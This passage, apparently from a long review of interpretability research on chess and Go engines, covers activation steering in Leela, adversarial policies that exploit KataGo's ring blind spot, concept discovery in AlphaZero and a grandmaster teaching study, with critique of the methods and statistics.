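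As a control, the researchers tried 50 random directions, choosing the strength of each push in the same way. These had much less effect, so the improvement doesn't come simply from pushing the network off its first choice. But the control doesn't rule out that the effective direction represents something cruder than safety, such as "play more captures and checks". Concepts that identify such moves well tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety concepts worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better than predicted.

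Steering recovered discarded answers and also found new ones. In the unfiltered set, it solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that Leela had solved before. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, which implies that a little under half of the 519 had no earlier answer to recover. Steering seems to have made Leela play more boldly. This helps in puzzles, where the winning move is so often a sacrifice, but it might well hurt in ordinary games.

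### What tree search does with these positions

Leela normally plays with Monte Carlo tree search, which corrects nearly all of these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine with different search budgets, once with its normal move probabilities and once with those from layer 13. These are the percentages of puzzles in which it played the correct first move:

| Search budget (positions) | Forgotten puzzles, normal | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 | Solved puzzles, layer 13 |
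|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 76.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 | 98.6 |
| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 | 99.6 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.97 |

The search succeeds because the correct move usually keeps enough probability, with a median of 16%, for the search to try it. The value network then rates the resulting position highly. Studying the network alone therefore shows a failure that rarely affects the full engine.

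The search results also rule out that Leela's training rewarded the wrong move. On the forgotten puzzles, the search used for self-play training gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, and a preference for safety that works well in normal games carried over to positions where it doesn't.

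### Does a discarded answer count as knowledge?

The discarded move is only partly latent knowledge. The network often computes it by look-ahead, but the value network's forecast would be much higher than 21.6% if it made full use of the move. That forecast is roughly what one would expect for a player who finds the winning move about 17% of the time, which is the average probability Leela gives it. Saying that Leela found a good candidate move and rejected it is probably more accurate than saying it knew the answer.

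Because Lichess supplies the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues could recognise the correct answers that the engine left unplayed. Someone without the solutions would see up to 16 different suggestions and have no obvious reason to prefer layer 12's. The final layer is the best guide on average, by almost 600 Elo points over layer 13, so suggestions from earlier layers are most useful as a list of candidates to check. Checking them is easy in chess, since one can play each candidate on the board and let the engine search from there.

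### Deeper layers at higher skill settings

A network can also compute its answer in different layers depending on the skill level it is told to play at. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. It takes an Elo rating as an input, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or a master.

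Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2,500 in steps of 100, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He summarised the results as an average depth:

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes from removing the heads in layer $\ell$. If removing the heads in layer 2 changed the score by 3 in total and removing those in layer 6 changed it by 1, the average depth would be 3.

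The average depth increased by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar moves by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount throughout, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew four- to eightfold in importance for the knight moves.

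Some of this shift is unrelated to finding good moves, because the average depth for blunders also increased, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even as the network became less likely to play them. Maia-3 has only eight layers and imitates people, so the result may not carry over to superhuman engines. Still, it suggests that a head or layer found at one skill setting may not play the same role at another.

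Litman's method can't determine whether Maia-3, at a low rating setting, finds the strong move but doesn't play it. A deep head might have little effect at a rating of 700 because it computes nothing useful there, or because later layers don't use what it computes.

### KataGo's blind spot

Leela's forgotten puzzles are positions where the network finds a better move than the one it plays. Researchers have also found positions where KataGo appears not to find a good move at all, even though it plays at a superhuman level.

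In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, but this only worked when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked that method and trained another attacker, which found a more interesting weakness.

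The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and it often revises this only one move before the capture. A person who knows the trick can anticipate it and defend fairly easily.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but it beat KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play well above human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

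One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have used the strategy against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other engines, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

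### How far retraining helped

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. The table gives the results of newly trained attackers. Most come from the two papers, and the 27% figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

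| Version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of this training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
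| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the attackers had different amounts of training. Retraining made attacks harder, but no defence came close to removing the weakness. One new attacker won 81% of games against the version from the nine rounds when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An attack using it beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

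People who learn about the ring have little trouble with its variants. KataGo learned to handle the variants it had seen but was still vulnerable to new ones. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had suggested that KataGo might almost have the right concept, with a bug or two that extra training could fix, or might have a huge number of misjudgements that attackers could keep finding. The later results look more like the second possibility, although training on a larger and more varied set of attacks might still teach it the general idea.

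KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is alive by a local method that fails on large rings. The transformer also lost, which is evidence against blaming convolutional networks alone. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause. If both players wrongly consider a ring safe, neither will try to capture it, so their games will keep reinforcing the mistake.

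They also describe the engines as failing to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn, which may be slightly too strong. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed only by the stone that completed the ring, and a few channels in layer 26 responded very differently. The network therefore has some information about the ring, but wrongly predicts whether it will survive. A probe might detect rings accurately without revealing this mistake.

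### Why an honest answer can be wrong

An honest reporter trained for KataGo would probably report that the ring is alive, because that is what the network has computed. Even a perfect solution to ELK would pass on the model's errors. In this case, a human simulator trained on the answers of amateurs who know the trick could give a better answer.

Some obvious checks would also fail. Comparing the answer with the forecast of who will win doesn't help, because the forecast depends on the same misjudgement. Asking another engine is not much better, since several share the weakness. More search helps, but the same network guides it, and even searching 10 million positions per move was often not enough.

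A proof is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the network's judgement. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 full-size-board problems for which programs have proved whether a group can survive. The programs save work by ignoring moves outside the area that matters to the group. Such proofs can give exact answers for testing an engine, but only for fights small enough to solve.

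In very small games, researchers can check every judgement a program makes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero-style programs with perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, a game about eating squares from a chocolate bar. The programs played well overall but still made decisive mistakes, often long before the end of the game. These mistakes were not apparent from the programs' high win rates.

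Go is far too large for this kind of check. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals used it to analyse their games, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before. A program trained specifically to make KataGo lose found the weakness. Anyone who extracts a surprising judgement from an engine could likewise train an opponent to refute it, though a failed attempt would not prove the judgement right.

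## Finding concepts that have no human name

McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the unexplained patterns in AlphaZero's later layers were unfamiliar ideas or artefacts. Schut and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, started from AlphaZero's decisions instead. They looked for directions in activation space that separate the plan AlphaZero chose from plans it rejected, and kept those that seemed both useful and new. Four grandmasters later studied puzzles based on some of these directions.

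The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that the concept helps with some task, so anyone who learns it should get better at that task. "Unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. The researchers test for the first requirement by teaching the concept, and they apply the second by favoring vectors made up mostly of zeros.

### From disagreements to plans

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues took two versions of it 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. They went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two policy networks preferred different moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint of this work, reports 3,974 such positions from 1,308 games.

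These positions are probably harder than average, but AlphaZero may learn some things late that people learn early, as with ladders in Go. Some disagreements may reflect only a choice between equally good moves, as in the Ruy Lopez.

For each position, the researchers ran MCTS and recorded the line it chose, with the best move for each side in turn. They also recorded lines that the search explored but rated lower or visited less. These lines had to fall short by at least 0.20 in value, 10% in visits, or both, because two nearly equal lines may differ for no interesting reason.

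In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

### The sparsest vector that fits

Suppose the chosen line is $T$ positions long, where $T$ is 5 or 10. Let $z^+_t$ be the activations at one layer for its position number $t$, and let $z^-_{t,j}$ be the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

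$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z^+_t \ \ge\ v\cdot z^-_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le \tilde{T}$$

where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, and $\tilde{T}$ is the last step at which a rejected line may branch off, usually $T-5$. In words, $v$ must score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, using as little weight as possible.

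As printed, this problem has a useless solution, in which every number in $v$ is zero. All the scores are then zero, so every inequality holds, and no other vector has a smaller sum. Schut and colleagues don't explain how they excluded this solution, either in the published formula or in the appendix of their preprint. A standard remedy is to require the chosen line's score to be higher by some margin, such as 1.

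For example, suppose there are three activations and three steps, and subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives $(1,0,0)$ at the first step, $(1,-1,0)$ at the second and $(0,-1,2)$ at the third. The first step requires the first number in $v$ to be at least 1. Setting it to exactly 1 also satisfies the second step, provided the second number isn't positive. Setting the second number to −1 would then satisfy the third step but add 1 to the sum of absolute values, whereas setting the third number to 0.5 adds only 0.5. The solution with the smallest sum is therefore $v=(1,0,0.5)$, which ignores the second activation and scores the chosen line exactly 1 higher than the rejected line at every step.

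The real problem has 16,384 activations at layer 19 and at most a few dozen inequalities. With so many numbers to adjust, a vector that satisfies all the inequalities will almost always exist, whether or not a concept lies behind the plan. Evidence of a concept therefore has to come from how the vector behaves in positions that weren't used to choose it.

### One vector per plan

A plan can also serve several purposes, but the method fits only one vector to it. Suppose the first activation measures space and the second measures king safety, and that the chosen line is better by 1 on both at every step. Then $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ all meet a margin of 1 with the same objective value. The solver might return a vector for space, king safety or a mixture of the two, and each would pick out different positions as further examples. Adding more rejected lines reduces this ambiguity, which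 is one reason the researchers used them. They acknowledge that a plan may involve several concepts and call studying how these combine a natural next step.

They also distinguish plans that increase something good from plans that avoid something bad, and they reverse the inequalities for the second kind. Reversing every inequality turns the solution $v$ into $-v$, so the optimisation alone doesn't show whether AlphaZero played a move to activate its own pieces or to avoid having them shut out of the game.

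A more worrying possibility is that some vectors only track how well the player is doing. The search chose its line because that line had a higher value, so such a vector would satisfy most of the inequalities for almost any plan. The preference for sparse vectors makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The method is also limited to concepts that a linear vector can represent. This is a reasonable starting point because linear probes have recovered many concepts from chess networks, but Pálsson and Björnsson's compressed network held information about White's queen that a linear probe could hardly recover. The method further assumes that the vector is sparse, which favours concepts that depend on a few individual activations over ones spread across thousands.

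### Checks on known concepts

Before looking for unknown concepts, Schut and colleagues tested the optimisation on labelled ones. For a concept visible in a single position, they required $v\cdot z\ge 0$ in each of many positions known to contain it. They report that this produced high-quality vectors from relatively little data, which shows that the optimisation can recover a known direction when people supply the right examples. Finding an unknown concept is much harder, because each vector starts from one plan and nobody knows which other positions share the idea.

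Schut and colleagues' preprint adds an amplification experiment to this validation, pushing the network's activations along a concept vector and measuring how its play changes. Sandmann and colleagues later steered Leela in much the same way. The two filters test whether a concept is teachable and new, but not whether it caused AlphaZero's choice. Amplification would therefore be especially useful for the discovered concepts, with pushes along random directions as a control.

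### Can another network learn from it?

The first filter needs more examples of each concept, called prototypes. To find them, the researchers ran MCTS on other positions and kept those where the same vector scored the chosen line at least as high as a rejected one at every step. Some matches will be accidental. If each step were an independent coin flip, an irrelevant vector would pass all five steps in one position in 32, and the real rate is probably higher because successive positions are so similar. The researchers filtered the prototypes further before using them.

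They then chose a student, which was an earlier version of AlphaZero that played reasonable chess but didn't yet seem to know the concept. Specifically, they took the latest saved version whose preferred move matched the final network's in less than 20% of the prototypes. The student trained on some of the prototypes to reduce

$$\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x),\,\pi_s(x)\big)$$

where $\pi_t(x)$ and $\pi_s(x)$ are the teacher's and student's move probabilities in position $x$, and KL measures how far apart they are. It is zero when they agree exactly. The test was how often the student then chose the teacher's move in prototypes it had not seen.

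Training on a stronger player's moves should improve a weak student in any set of positions. As a control, the researchers therefore trained other copies of the student on the teacher's moves in random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts with reported results, students trained on prototypes improved much more. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level on the concept that self-play would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach.

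The students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions, which weakens the case that each student learned a particular concept. Prototypes may simply be clearer or more instructive positions, perhaps because the chosen line is so much better than the alternative. The same result would be expected if some vectors tracked general success. The published results used a student with 16,000 training iterations. Kramnik had found that a version at that stage had a crude sense of piece values, so such a student still has a lot of ordinary chess to learn.

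It would help to compare students taught different concepts. If a student taught concept A improved far more on A than on B, and a student taught B improved far more on B, the lessons would have to be at least partly specific to the concept taught. Matching the random positions to the prototypes by difficulty would also help.

Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the concepts were filtered out at this stage. They give the figure when describing their rule for choosing a student, so some concepts may have been filtered out because no suitable student was available, not because teaching failed. Either way, most vectors that fit a plan did not lead to a teachable concept, which is expected because fitting a vector is so easy.

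### Do AlphaZero's games contain more ideas?

The researchers compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games to decide which layers to search. They fed positions from both into AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations at each layer, which is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce them all. They treated rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

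| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

The rank of AlphaZero's games is about 5% higher at layer 19, the last layer of the network's shared body, and 3% higher at layer 23, which is part of the policy output. The search for new concepts therefore focused on those two layers.

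The researchers argue that more varied positions in AlphaZero's games can't explain the higher rank inside the network, because the input rank is slightly lower for those games.

However, input rank mostly reflects which pieces can appear on which squares, and misses much of how they combine. Suppose a network's input records two facts, whether White has a pawn on h6 and whether Black's king is on g8. The human games contain positions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the engine's games also contain $(1,1)$. Both sets have input rank 2. Now suppose a layer keeps the two facts and adds a third activation that is 1 only when both are true. The human positions become $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, which still have rank 2. The engine's extra position becomes $(1,1,1)$, so the engine's set has rank 3.

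The higher rank in this example comes entirely from a new combination of pieces. That combination might reflect a new attacking idea or a quirk of the openings the engine plays. Even a network with random weights could turn new combinations into new directions, so running the comparison on an untrained AlphaZero would show how much of the 5% depends on what it learned. Comparing two separate samples of grandmasters' games would show how much the rank varies even when humans played all the games. Without these baselines, the result is consistent with AlphaZero having extra concepts but is weak evidence for them.

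### The novelty filter

The second filter applies the same comparison to individual concepts. From the activations for each set of games, the researchers computed a list of perpendicular directions. They then measured how well the first $k$ directions from each list could rebuild the concept vector:

$$\text{novelty}(k)=\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

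Here $u_i^h$ are the directions from human games, $u_i^a$ are the directions from AlphaZero's games, and the coefficients $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ give the best fit. The vector in the earlier example was $(1,0,0.5)$. With $k=2$, if the human directions are $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, they can't reproduce the vector's first number, which leaves an error of 1. If AlphaZero's directions are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, they reproduce the vector exactly, so the novelty score is 1.

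A concept passed only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ the researchers tried. This requirement removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the teaching test. Together, the two filters would leave about 175 of every 10,000 candidates.

The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions would probably fit them somewhat better even if the ideas were familiar. A useful control would be to find concept vectors in grandmasters' games and apply the same filter. If a large share of those also passed, the filter would do little to identify ideas that people lack.

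### New to human games or new to humans?

The filter measures whether a concept fits human games worse than AlphaZero's. This differs from whether people know it in several ways:

- Players may understand a plan and avoid it because it is risky, exhausting or easy to get wrong with little time left. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero trained to play optimally, whereas people also play to exploit a tired or weaker opponent.
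- Games record only the moves people made. A grandmaster may have considered an idea for half an hour before rejecting it.
- AlphaZero's network supplies the activations for both sets of games. If it doesn't represent some human idea, that idea can't count as human knowledge in this comparison.
- An idea can be common in human games but explain little of the variation between positions, which would put it far down the list of directions.

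The researchers say that judging novelty is partly subjective, because almost any complex concept is related to something players already know, such as a sacrifice for long-term advantage. They count a familiar idea in an unfamiliar setting as potentially new, in line with their broad definition of $M-H$. They describe the concept behind the queen retreat roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board. The move might surprise a strong player, but that description would not. They also argue that putting any concept into words makes it sound familiar, because the words already belong to familiar ideas.

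*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) takes this last point further, arguing that people will need new words for machine concepts. It cites the AlphaZero work as showing that such concepts can be alien but learnable. The evidence that they are alien is thinner than this suggests, since it rests on a comparison of games and experts' impressions of a few examples. A claim of novelty also becomes very hard to refute if every description of a new concept sounds old, because a familiar description then can't count against it. A more direct test would be to ask many strong players to sort the prototypes into groups without telling them which came from the same vector. If they consistently recovered the groups, they would already recognise the concept, whether or not they had a name for it.

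Lomasov and colleagues point out that the concept search used only standard chess positions. Testing the vectors in Chess960 could show whether they capture general plans or depend on familiar arrangements of pieces, though AlphaZero would also be playing a variant it wasn't trained on.

### Describing a concept by its neighbours

Schut and colleagues tried to make the discovered concepts easier to understand by fitting a graph that links them to strategic themes and to Stockfish's scores. The weight of each link depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. One discovered concept, whose examples include a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice, has a positive link to White's space and a negative link from it. The researchers' explanation is that the plan gains space, which is easier when White has little to begin with. The concept also has positive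 links to and from recapturing a piece.

This explanation is plausible but flexible, since both positive and negative links are taken as support for it. Schut and colleagues report in their preprint that the graph contains 29% of all possible links, after they dropped 580 of 1,371 concepts. A typical concept is therefore linked to more than a quarter of the others, which leaves a lot of room to pick out the links that make sense. Even a reliable graph would describe a new concept only by its relation to old ones. That could help a player get started, but it would leave out anything the old concepts don't cover.

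### A dictionary of features in Leela

Sparse autoencoders can get around the limit of one vector per plan by learning many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and nobody has to label it in advance. Board games are convenient for testing the technique because researchers can check features against the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) did this with networks trained on chess and Othello.

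*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) combined this technique with a comparison of better and worse lines. Poupart started from about 200,000 positions in games between engines and sampled lines from Leela's network outputs, without using search visit counts. For each comparison, he gave the autoencoder the activations from the starting position together with those from a later position in a good or bad line.

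The dictionary has two parts. Common features, $c$, should describe what the two lines share, and differentiating features, $d$, should describe what sets them apart. Training encourages this by adding the penalty

$$\|c^+-c^-\|_1+\|d^+\odot d^-\|_1$$

where $+$ marks the good line, $-$ marks the bad line, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If $c^+=(2,1)$ and $c^-=(2,0)$, the first term is 1. If $d^+=(3,0)$ and $d^-=(1,2)$, the second term is 3, because one differentiating feature is active in both lines. The penalty disappears only when the common features match exactly and no differentiating feature is active in both.

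The dictionary had 2,048 features, of which about 73 were active at a time. They reproduced Leela's 256 activations per square with an $r^2$ of 0.81. But the features did little to separate good lines from bad ones. A linear probe that used them to classify positions by type of line had an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of only 0.54 to 0.58. Random guessing between equal numbers of each would give 0.5. Poupart's text also contradicts his results table on whether the common or the differentiating features did better.

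This weak result gives some reason to doubt that general success can easily be read from a single direction, at least in this network and with these features. But it may not apply to AlphaZero, because the two studies chose their lines differently and Poupart's probe evaluated positions one at a time, while the AlphaZero method only has to rank two lines from the same starting position.

Poupart selected examples by hand to show what individual features might mean. One feature seems to respond to the protection of pieces, and in one position it is active on the king, on a safe square for it and on the path between them. Another seems to mark threats by rooks. Both are familiar ideas. Other features are clearly unwanted, such as one that responds mostly to the corner square a1 and one that is active on almost every square in one line but inactive elsewhere. Poupart shows that a dictionary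 can produce recognisable chess features without labels. He did not test whether they were new or try to teach them to another player, so the study offers little evidence about $M-H$.

### Shapes in KataGo's value network

In Go, the obvious candidates for nameless concepts are shapes, meaning arrangements of stones that matter together. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for these by removing stones from a board and recording how KataGo's value network responded. If $v(T)$ is the log odds of a win for White when only the stones in set $T$ remain, the interaction among the stones in set $S$ is

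$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The interaction between two stones is the value with both, minus the value with each one alone, plus the value with neither. If those values are 1.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the interaction is 0.6, so the pair is worth 0.6 more than the two stones separately. Zhou and colleagues also measured interactions that take effect when any one of a group of stones is present.

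Ten stones already have 1,024 subsets, so the researchers analysed only five black and five white stones on each board and treated the rest as fixed background. A sum of interactions can reproduce any function of ten stones, so the important result is that relatively few interactions are needed. More than 90% had small effects, which left roughly 100 to 250 that mattered on each board.

Removing stones creates very lopsided boards that would rarely occur in KataGo's training. The researchers found that KataGo's log odds levelled off on these boards, which produced spurious interactions among large groups of stones. They corrected for the average effect of having more stones of one colour, which made the large interactions much weaker. The correction can't make the boards realistic, so some of the remaining interactions may still reflect KataGo's behaviour on unusual positions.

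Because 100 interactions are still far too many to learn, Zhou and colleagues looked for smaller combinations of stones that appear in many of them. They annotated 50 by hand with guidance from professional players and gave each a score:

$$\varphi(T)=\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{|T|}{|S|}\big[I_{\text{and}}(S)+I_{\text{or}}(S)\big]$$

A positive score means the combination favours White. In several cases, adding a white stone to a combination lowered its score, and the professionals agreed that the stone was a wasted move.

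That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a larger combination can score lower even when the extra stone helps. Suppose stones 2, 3 and 8 have an interaction of 1, adding stone 1 creates an interaction of 0.2 among all four, and all other interactions are zero. Stone 1 then improves White's position by 0.2. But the score for stones 2, 3 and 8 is $1+\tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.2=1.15$, while the score for all four is only 0.2, because it excludes the interaction among stones 2, 3 and 8 alone.

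Other scores puzzled the professionals. In one game, a combination of four stones scored +1.34, but replacing one stone with another changed the score to −1.71. Zhou and colleagues present such conflicts as possible new insights. The conflicts could equally come from unrealistic boards, from the way the score divides up interactions, or from mistakes in KataGo's judgement, which the ring attacks show can be large. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the shapes helped anyone play better, which is one of the main reasons the AlphaZero study is more convincing.

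### Concepts written as programs

A more recent method does not use activations. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) have a language model write short programs that return true or false for any chess position. They call each program a motif and keep it if, across 200,000 positions, it is true more often when the player to move is winning than when they are losing. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. If a new motif overlaps heavily with an existing one, they keep it only if it separates winning from losing positions better.

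To explain a move, the method searches for useful motifs that are true after the engine's move and false after a weaker alternative. Press and Golubev then test the motifs on positions that were not used to select them. A third of these positions are "nearby negatives", reached by following the engine's good line at first and then playing a weaker move that throws away the advantage. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones well, but it was also true of a nearby negative, so it did little to explain why one side had the advantage.

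Researchers could test concept vectors the same way. If a vector still gave a line a high score after one bad move had ruined the plan, it would probably be tracking something incidental that the good positions had in common. Comparing against random positions from AlphaZero's games is a much easier test.

A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the good positions, the bad positions and the nearby negatives. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 0.031 when asked directly for motifs and 0.296 with the new method, the best result among eight language models. Random answers would average about 0.35 under this rule, so the scores are still low. Many motifs give the same answer for a whole group of similar positions and score zero.

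Fifteen titled players preferred the new method's explanations to the direct ones in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9%. The preference was stronger on questions where the players agreed with each other. Press and Golubev also applied the method to Go, draughts and shogi without further tuning.

They do not claim to recover the engine's own reasoning. A motif can distinguish winning positions from losing ones without playing any part in how Stockfish evaluates them. The language models learned about chess from people, and many of their motifs are standard ideas such as extra material or having both bishops. But a program can define a concept exactly even when there is no word for it. For example, one motif from Anthropic's Opus 5 is true when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent.

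## Teaching the discovered concepts to four grandmasters

An earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from the prototypes. To find out whether people could too, Schut and colleagues tried some of the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, gives ratings of 2,700 to 2,800 Elo for three of them and 2,600 to 2,700 for the other. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the Lichess blog, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published results don't match the scores to the players' names.

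The study had three phases:

1. Each player spent two hours on 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts, and wrote down a move and their thoughts about each position.
2. The player spent an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles. These showed its main line and some of the alternatives it had searched.
3. The player spent another two hours on new puzzles, again four per concept.

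The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase. Each player got different concepts, so the study covered 13, about a tenth of those the researchers had found. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. They worked at home, with about ten minutes for each puzzle and five for each solution, or slightly less if they had 16 puzzles.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave a wrong reason for it. Only the first move had to match, so one player scored a point in the third phase for a knight move despite missing AlphaZero's follow-up two moves later, which returned the other knight to its starting square.

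| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 | 1 |
| All | 13/52 (25%) | 24/51 (47%) | 11 |

All four improved. The last player's score has a small inconsistency that hardly affects the overall result. The article reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits a final score of 7 out of 16, and Schut's thesis also gives that score, as 44%. With 15 puzzles, the gain would be 9 points.

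### The reported standard error is too small

The players' scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept (11/13), with a standard error of 0.12, which is impossible with these scores. If it were correct, the gain would be seven standard errors above zero, which would be overwhelming evidence of improvement.

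If $d_i$ is the change for concept $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average change, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}{13\times 12}}$$

For this to equal 0.12, the squared deviations would have to add up to about 2.2. But each of the two concepts that fell must have dropped by at least one puzzle, which puts it at least 1.85 below the average, so together they contribute at least 6.8 to that sum.

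The smallest possible standard error comes from making the changes as even as the reported counts allow. If two concepts fell by 1 each, the eight that rose must have gained 13 between them, and the most even split is five gains of 2 and three gains of 1. The squares of all the changes then add up to 25. Subtracting $13\bar d^2$, which is 9.3, leaves squared deviations of 15.7, so

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{15.7}{156}}\approx 0.32$$

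This set of changes also fits the four players' individual totals. It gives a 95% confidence interval for the gain of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, and a gain this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

The true standard error may be larger. Two gains of 3 and one fall of 2 could still match the totals, but the standard error would then be 0.41 and the interval would just include zero. Schut and colleagues don't list the change for each concept, and they withhold the players' individual answers for privacy. The thesis repeats the 0.12 with the results but doesn't show how it was calculated. It may be the square of the standard error, since 0.35 squared is about 0.12, but that is a guess.

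A cruder test uses only the direction of each change. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 concepts that changed would rise about 5.5% of the time. Testing for a change in either direction doubles this to about 11%. If nobody learned anything and every puzzle had the same 36% chance of being solved, about 4.6 concepts would rise, 4.6 would fall and 3.7 would stay the same on average.

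So the scores probably did improve, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the article's figures, and the size of the improvement is very uncertain. It is also hard to tell which concepts the players learned, because under the same assumption of no learning, about 13% of concepts would show a gain of two or more puzzles out of four by luck.

### Provoking a pawn before sacrificing the queen

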